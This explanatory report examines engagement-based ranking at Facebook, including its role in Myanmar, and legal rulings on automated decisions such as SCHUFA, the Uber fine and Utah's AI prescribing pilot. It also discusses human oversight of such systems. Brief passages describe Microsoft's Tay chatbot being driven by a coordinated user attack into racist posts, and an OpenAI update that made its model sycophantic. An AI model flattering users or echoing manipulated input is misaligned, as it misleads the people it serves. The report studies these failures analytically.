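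Leaving out those adjustments and many other inputs, the expected points for a post are roughly

1 × P(like) + 5 × P(reaction) + 30 × P(comment),

where each P is the predicted probability that the user will respond in that way. Here are two invented posts:

| Post | Like | Reaction | Comment | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a new puppy | 10% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.30 |
| Rumour about a politician | 3% | 3% | 2% | 0.78 |

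The puppy gets more responses in total and would rank first if they all counted equally. The rumour ranks first because people argue about it. Most of its points come from comments, so it would still rank first, by 0.63 to 0.25, if reactions didn't count.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change would improve people's well-being by encouraging them to interact with friends and family instead of passively watching videos. Internal memos show that Facebook was also responding to a fall in comments, likes and shares throughout 2017. According to the US broadcaster KEYT, Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 users in five countries, who cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. The survey therefore supported favouring friends more than it supported making a comment worth 30 likes. According to one internal memo, posts shared by close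 friends were more trustworthy and meaningful. But the extra points for comments and shares outweighed that benefit.

The change partly worked by Facebook's own measures. People spent less time on the site, as the company had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. But in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users reported that the quality of their feeds had declined.

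### What spread, and what people then wrote

Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and that publishers and political parties were changing what they wrote. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained in an email that its most divisive posts were spreading while its videos and articles about animals did poorly.

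These people had an interest in blaming Facebook, since the change had cost many publishers traffic and a party may prefer not to take responsibility for its attacks. But they were admitting something unflattering, and their accounts agree. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change has spurred an angry ...* adds some outside evidence, an analysis by the tracking company NewsWhip which found that articles on divisive subjects such as abortion and guns had become more prominent. Neither the complaints nor the analysis can separate the effects of the ranking from those of the politics of those years as well as an A/B test could.

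The parties' response is an example of performative prediction. It doesn't depend on retraining, because even a fixed formula that rewards arguments leads people to start them. Retraining can then strengthen the effect, because the model learns from feeds that contain more arguments.

Some of the labels were misleading. The fullest account is *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). From 2017, Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Zuckerberg had publicly encouraged users to press the angry face to show that they disliked something, but pressing it made Facebook show them similar posts more often. A comment containing only a full stop counted as 15 likes, and some people posted such comments to push a post up the feed.

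In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic language or low-quality news. Critics of the press coverage thought it gave too much importance to anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that all five new emojis had the same weight, and the Cato Institute pointed out that people used "love" far more often. In one week, they pressed "angry" 429 million times, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points per reaction, anger would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three buttons. This is a fair reply to the claim that anger dominated the whole feed, but it doesn't answer the finding about harmful posts, because a small total can still matter a great deal to the posts where it is concentrated.

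### What Facebook changed

Facebook's staff proposed several remedies, and the company slowly adopted some of them. It cut the value of every reaction from five likes to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it reduced the angry reaction to zero, raised "love" and "sad" to two, and stopped counting single-character comments. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence but were as active as before. Because the company made these changes together, the improvement may not be due to the change to the angry reaction alone. Still, the result suggests that reducing harmful posts does not have to reduce activity.

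A second remedy was to remove the extra points that the software gave to posts it predicted would attract comments and shares as they passed from one person to the next. Early tests showed that this reduced false content about health and civic matters, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but didn't want to launch the change if it significantly reduced interactions, according to a memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

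Other safeguards failed because scores had no upper limit. When Facebook judged a post to be harmful, it could halve the post's score. An average post scored a few hundred, so this usually pushed the post far down the feed. But a few posts scored as high as a billion, and half of that was still enough to put a post at the top.

Facebook denied that its ranking was the source of political division. Its spokesman said division had been growing in the US for decades before social media. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said people will find ways to exploit any such system and that the company had a team to reduce the harm. Both points are reasonable, but neither contradicts the researchers' narrower finding that the formula gave harmful posts an advantage.

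### Myanmar

The most serious accusation against Facebook's ranking concerns the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. From August 2017, the country's security forces killed thousands of them and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. The accusation concerns the ranking system in use at the time, which already favoured posts that people reacted to. The "meaningful social interactions" change came five months after the violence began, so it can't have caused it.

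In March 2018, the chair of the United Nations fact-finding mission on the atrocities said that social media had played a "determining role", Time reported. In its report that August, the mission called the role of social media "significant" and described Facebook as a useful instrument for spreading hatred in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet (quoted in Euronews, 2018). The mission had not established how far posts had led to real violence and, according to Silicon Republic, called for an independent and thorough examination of the question. One of its three members later said that the mission had no information about how the ranking algorithms worked.

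Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) concludes that Facebook's algorithms actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that the company, now called Meta, "substantially contributed" to the abuses. It cites leaked research showing that ranking by engagement favours inflammatory posts. It argues that Myanmar's feeds were full of such posts, many from the army and Buddhist nationalist groups, which had learned how to make them spread, and that dehumanising propaganda makes mass violence more likely. It adds that the company should have foreseen the danger, because activists had repeatedly warned it between 2012 and 2017.

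The first and last steps have good support, but there is less evidence about what the algorithms did in Myanmar before the violence. In 2014, Facebook offered stickers with a peaceful message that people could place on hateful posts. According to an activist, the software counted each sticker as more engagement, so the stickers made the posts more visible. This is the same error as counting an angry face as approval, but the evidence for it comes from people's observations, not the company's measurements. The clearest measurement shows what the software could do three years after the killings. In 2020, Facebook investigated a video by a leading anti-Rohingya preacher and found that more than 70% of its views came from automatic recommendations.

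Ranking is also hard to separate from other failures. In mid-2014, Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar. The UN mission reported four times a post that had led to calls for a man's death, and each time Facebook replied that the post didn't break its rules. In 2016 the company introduced a programme in Myanmar that paid publishers according to clicks and views. Legitimate news outlets made up six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook there in 2015, but only two of the top ten in 2017. A chronological feed would still have contained many hateful posts if nobody removed them and publishers earned money from them.

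The third step requires comparing people who saw the propaganda with people who didn't. A study of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, cited by Amnesty International, found 65% to 77% more killings in villages that could receive a radio station broadcasting hatred. Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for Facebook in Myanmar. Victoire Rio, a researcher who worked there, thinks the campaigns helped build public support for the army's violence, but acknowledges the difficulty of tying the events of 2017 to individual posts.

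These gaps weaken Amnesty International's conclusion less than they would weaken a claim that Facebook caused the killings. Under the human rights standards Amnesty applies, a company contributes to abuse if it makes the abuse easier for someone else to commit or gives them an incentive to commit it, and what the company should have foreseen also counts. There is a strong case that Facebook contributed to abuse in this sense. No one knows how many fewer people would have died with a different ranking system.

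According to Fortune (2022), Meta had long maintained that malicious people misused a neutral platform. In 2018 it admitted it hadn't done enough to prevent people from using Facebook to incite violence. It removed army leaders' accounts and hired more Burmese speakers. When Amnesty International asked what it had done about its algorithms before 2017, Meta declined to answer because of pending lawsuits.

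In one of those lawsuits, *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, ruled against Rohingya plaintiffs. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that the plaintiffs' account was true, so they did not decide the question of cause. They held that a US law protecting websites from liability for users' posts barred the claims. The plaintiffs asked the full court to reconsider, and Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* reports that Meta opposed the request.

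### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours it repeated users' racist remarks and then produced its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. A week later, Microsoft accidentally released it again during testing, and it posted about drugs (Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*).

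Microsoft's apology for Tay, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), attributes the chatbot's behaviour to a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability Microsoft had overlooked despite filters, user studies and stress tests. It doesn't explain how Tay learned. People often cite Tay as a machine that learned racism from its users, and Microsoft's publicity encouraged that view. Tay's website said "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", a line quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

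Several explanations of Tay's behavior fit the public record. Tay may simply have copied messages, which requires no learning. It may have stored users' phrases and reused them with other users, without changing its underlying model. Or Microsoft may have retrained the model on conversations during the day. The remedy would be to disable a feature in the first case, delete the stored phrases in the second, and restore an older model in the third. If copying was the main problem, Tay is poor evidence about continuous training.

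According to Microsoft, its earlier chatbot XiaoIce was talking to about 40 million people in China without a scandal like Tay's. But success with ordinary users was a weak test of what would happen on Twitter, where users were trying to make Tay misbehave. OpenAI had the opposite problem nine years later, when its safety tests concentrated on malicious users but the flattery came partly from ordinary people pressing a button to show they liked an answer.

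### Reading records that companies control

Company records are good evidence of what employees knew and what managers decided. They are most convincing when they contradict what the company told the public. In 2017, for example, Facebook said that it weighted emoji reactions "a little more than likes", but internally it gave each reaction five times the weight of a like. OpenAI's admission that it released an update despite its testers' doubts is also credible, because the company had little to gain by inventing it.

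The developer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first explanation of the update that made its model more sycophantic "relatively thin" and welcomed the second as much more thorough (Willison (2025)). Even the second contains no figures for how much sycophancy increased, how users voted in the A/B test, or how many people acted on bad advice, so readers can't check OpenAI's explanation.

Leaked records are also incomplete. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed thousands of pages in 2021, and journalists chose which of them to report. Gizmodo, which published some of the documents, called them unfiltered but fragmented. A memo may record one employee's opinion, a proposal the company rejected, or an experiment whose later results nobody leaked. The documents are therefore better evidence that Facebook had a warning than of how typical that warning was.

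Accurate figures can also mislead. In October 2020, Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the hate speech Facebook removed, its software found about 94% before anyone reported it. According to an internal document from 2019, the company acted on only an estimated 2% of the hate speech on the site. Both figures could be true, but a reader who saw only the first might think the problem was nearly solved. If users post 10,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 200, of which its software found 188, the first figure is 94% and the second is 2%.

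The companies could settle some of these disputes with experiments they already run. Facebook once turned off safety measures for some users to see whether the measures worked, and those users saw more misinformation and more shocking posts. Such a test can measure what a ranking system shows people, but is much less suited to measuring violence. Someone who never uses Facebook can still be attacked by a neighbour who does, so the harm wouldn't stay within the group whose feeds had changed.

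## Court and regulator rulings on decisions taken without a human

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. The best-known cases on this right concern credit scores and Uber drivers' accounts.

### The test in Article 22

Article 22 applies to decisions about an individual that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. Stopping someone's benefits has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. Declining one card payment probably isn't significant enough, because the customer can usually pay another way, but closing the customer's account might be. Choosing which advertisement someone sees generally isn't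 significant enough, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), so most of the advertising systems that retrain every few minutes fall outside the rule.

A company may still automate a significant decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

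This human intervention comes after the decision, and only for people who ask for it. PPC Land reports that nearly two in five residents surveyed by the Dutch data protection authority didn't know they had this right.

Article 22 also doesn't distinguish between a fixed formula and a model that learns. It doesn't give anyone the right to have a person check the training labels or approve the next version of the model.

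### When a score counts as a decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union gave "decision" a broad meaning in its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that supplies lenders with scores estimating how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

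The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain the score to her, because it wouldn't have made a decision.

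The judgment left the German court to determine whether national law provided a valid exception. It did not ban credit scoring or set a figure for how much reliance on a score is too much. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score clearly draws strongly on it, but this is less clear for a bank that refuses 60 of them after looking at their income and savings. SCHUFA's legal position therefore depends partly on how its customers use the score, which it may not be able to observe.

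SCHUFA calculated the credit score automatically, but bank employees could still formally take part in the lending decision. The ruling did not depend on how SCHUFA collected feedback or whether it retrained its model.

According to PPC Land, Austria's data protection authority ruled some credit-scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, and a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores that November. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

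### Uber's automatic suspensions

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty for fully automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber's software temporarily closed drivers' accounts when it detected signs of fraud or when their customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, it closed the accounts permanently. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were closed.

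The Reuters journalist Toby Sterling explains in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the suspected frauds included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. A driver who avoided a closed road could look much like one making a detour to raise the fare, and someone who phoned the driver might have been able to tell the difference.

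According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained about Uber to the French data protection authority (CNIL) on behalf of 171 French drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The same complaint had already led to a €10 million fine for failing to inform drivers properly and a €290 million fine for sending their data to the United States.

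The latest decision covers conduct from 2018 to 2022. The authority found that no human had intervened in the closures and that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automatic decisions. Uber had stopped both practices by the time of the fine.

The regulation caps such fines at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion and the fine was 46% of that. The fine depends heavily on the company's size, so it can't be used to estimate what the drivers lost.

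Uber disputes the facts and the size of the fine. It says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent removal. It also says few drivers were affected, citing the 126 it removed in Europe for low ratings in 2021. *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a company statement to the Associated Press, which said the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that drivers can appeal against Uber's decisions.

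The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber told another news site it no longer removes drivers permanently through automated systems alone. "No longer" suggests that it once did, which seems inconsistent with "never", although the wording may be the journalists'. The full decision hadn't been published when the article appeared, so outsiders couldn't compare the evidence on each side.

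Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board wrote on 8 October 2026 that no court had made a final decision. The outcome is hard to predict. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR.

The authority ruled on Uber's procedure and didn't measure how many closures were mistaken. The lack of human involvement would be equally unlawful whether 95% or 30% of the suspended drivers had cheated. The authority also hasn't published the total number of drivers affected, since the figure of 126 removals covers only one year and excludes temporary suspensions. The case is therefore weak evidence about the software's accuracy, though it is strong evidence that regulators will punish this kind of automation.

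The authority found that the decisions were automated, and the software used trip data and customer ratings as inputs. PPC Land calls this "a closed loop", although software can monitor drivers and act on the data without being retrained on the results. Neither the authority nor Uber has said publicly whether the company retrained its fraud model on past suspensions. If it did, it would have had the same selective-labels problem as a bank that blocks payments.

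Employee involvement isn't a complete defence. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's removal of drivers for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court wasn't satisfied that their role had been much more than symbolic.

### Changes to the European rules

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. Under the present text, a company that relies on the contract exception has to show that automation is necessary, which is difficult if an employee could make the same decision. Under the proposal, having a human who could make the decision would not prevent the company from fully automating it. The proposal would also change Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions.

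The new text was still a proposal in August 2026. According to PPC Land, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have looked different if the text had been law at the time. That seems right for the suspensions, which Uber could have defended as necessary for its contracts with drivers. The finding that Uber hadn't informed drivers properly would be less likely to change, because it rests on Article 13.

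The AI Act instead regulates how companies design certain systems. Its Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit and public benefits. This means overseers should know the system's limits, be aware of automation bias and, where appropriate, be able to disregard, override or stop the system, according to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026). This duty was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027.

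The AI Act, unlike Article 22, deals directly with systems that keep learning after their release. Under its Article 15, makers of high-risk systems must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. This duty would cover police software that keeps learning from the patrols it directs.

### The choice for British companies

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, companies can automate significant decisions in many more circumstances. As safeguards, they must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal guide for London councils, calls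 the change a "new freedom" but notes that equality and administrative law still apply.

The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has published draft guidance on what "meaningful" requires. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, human involvement has to be active rather than token, and the reviewer should have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, so an employee who sets a bank's threshold for blocking payments is not a human in the loop for any particular payment.

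The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that employers can either involve a person meaningfully, in which case the rules on automated decisions don't apply, or automate fully and provide the safeguards those rules require.

This can give two rejected job applicants different rights. Suppose software rejects one applicant alone, while a recruiter rejects another after spending two minutes on the same software's advice. If those two minutes count as meaningful involvement, only the first applicant has a right under these rules to obtain human intervention and contest the rejection, even though the second may have had a less careful decision than the first would get on appeal. The American privacy group EPIC makes a related criticism of the draft guidance, which it says addresses "an extremely narrow area" because it covers only consequential decisions with no meaningful human involvement.

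The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions in recruitment without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common this is, but the finding suggests that companies sometimes remove human involvement without deciding to.

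In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for clearer safeguards for automated decisions, a single AI regulator, and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee says that the mere presence of a human in the loop isn't enough to make their involvement meaningful. According to Crick, the committee's standard is that reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. The HMRC staff who suspended child benefit by hand would probably have struggled to meet that standard.

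These recommendations are not legally binding. The government's reply was due by 14 November, but the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, complained that none had appeared.

### Utah's staged withdrawal of the doctor

Regulators can also remove the human gradually. Utah already allowed one company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, continuing treatments that a clinician had chosen. On 5 October 2026, a pilot began in the state in which an AI system from another company, Nolla Health, chooses and prescribes acne treatments for new patients without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

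| Patients | What the doctor does | Where the human stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect | In the loop |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | Out of the loop for each decision, but able to correct it later |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | Out of the loop, and most decisions get no review |

This is a sensible order, because the doctor checks most closely while least is known about the system. But 500 patients are too few to rule out rare mistakes. Suppose one decision in 500 is dangerous, and the doctor recognises every dangerous decision they see. The chance that the first 100 patients include no dangerous decision is

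(499/500)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 82%.

For all 500 patients, the chance is about 37%, so the pilot could easily reach its last stage with a perfect record despite a dangerous fault.

The weekly sample is weaker still. If the doctor checks 50 decisions at random, the chance of finding nothing wrong is

(499/500)⁵⁰ ≈ 90%.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous decision, the doctor would have to check about 1,500 decisions, which takes 30 weeks at 50 a week. If the system treated 1,000 patients a week, it would make about 60 dangerous decisions in that time, and the doctor would see about three of them on average.

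Checking the cases where the system is least certain can make dangerous decisions easier to find. Suppose half of the dangerous decisions fall among the least certain tenth of cases. The rate in that group is then one in 100, and checking 50 of those cases finds at least one dangerous decision about 40% of the time, compared with 10% for a random sample of 50. But a doctor who checked only those cases would miss all the mistakes the system makes with confidence, so part of the sample still has to be random.

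Nolla's AI can prescribe only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. It can't prescribe isotretinoin pills, an acne treatment that can cause severe birth defects. This restriction probably protects patients more than checking a sample of decisions does, because it limits the harm from every decision, including those nobody checks.

The early reviews also apply only to the version of the system that the doctor reviewed. If Nolla retrained its model after the 500th patient, a doctor would check only a weekly sample of the new version's decisions from the start. The state would have to send each substantially changed model back through the earlier stages to keep the protection they provide.

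### Whether required reviewers become a formality

Crick describes a 2022 review by Ben Green of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that many of the policies assume abilities that people have failed to show in experiments, and that having a human reviewer gives false reassurance about a flawed system. The experiments on automation bias and on judges' overrides support the first claim. The second is harder to test, but Uber's defence shows why it is plausible. A company under investigation has good reason to point to its human reviewers whether or not they change anything.

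Defenders of human review reply that it fails when organisations set it up badly. Crick, chief scientific adviser to a UK government department but writing in a personal capacity, thinks a reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on an independent judgement within the time available. The Dutch authority's draft guidance from 2025 requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use that authority when they should. The ICO's *Human review* calls for reviewers with knowledge, experience, authority and independence.

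Time is the easiest of these to check. A reviewer with 400 suspended drivers to consider in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If looking at the route and calling the driver takes ten minutes, one reviewer can handle 48 drivers a day, and the company needs nine reviewers. A company that employs only one has in effect decided not to give most drivers a real review, even if its policy requires one.

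Information matters at least as much, as the benefit cases showed. Outsiders find it harder to tell whether a reviewer has authority, because a reviewer may be free on paper to overrule the software but have to justify every disagreement to a manager. For this reason, a 2024 paper by Laux, cited by Crick, covers the incentives and capacity of the institution that employs the reviewers as well as the reviewers themselves.

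A reviewer who reverses 1% of decisions may be working carefully on an accurate system or approving an inaccurate system's decisions without checking them, so the reversal rate alone doesn't show whether the review is real. A company could test this by secretly adding cases whose right answer it already knows, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. If a reviewer approved 15 of 20 plainly mistaken suspensions, the company would know that the review wasn't working. Regulators could ask for such results and would learn more from them than from a job description.

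Crick also cites a 2023 paper by Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, who point out that people may be involved in these systems to justify a decision, take responsibility for it or slow the process down, as well as to catch errors. A driver who loses their income may reasonably want someone to hear their side even if the outcome stays the same. But these purposes need different arrangements. Someone who explains decisions to drivers needs good information but perhaps no power to reverse them, while someone who catches mistakes needs both. If a rule requires only "human involvement", a company can comply by having someone explain decisions and tell the public that this person catches mistakes.
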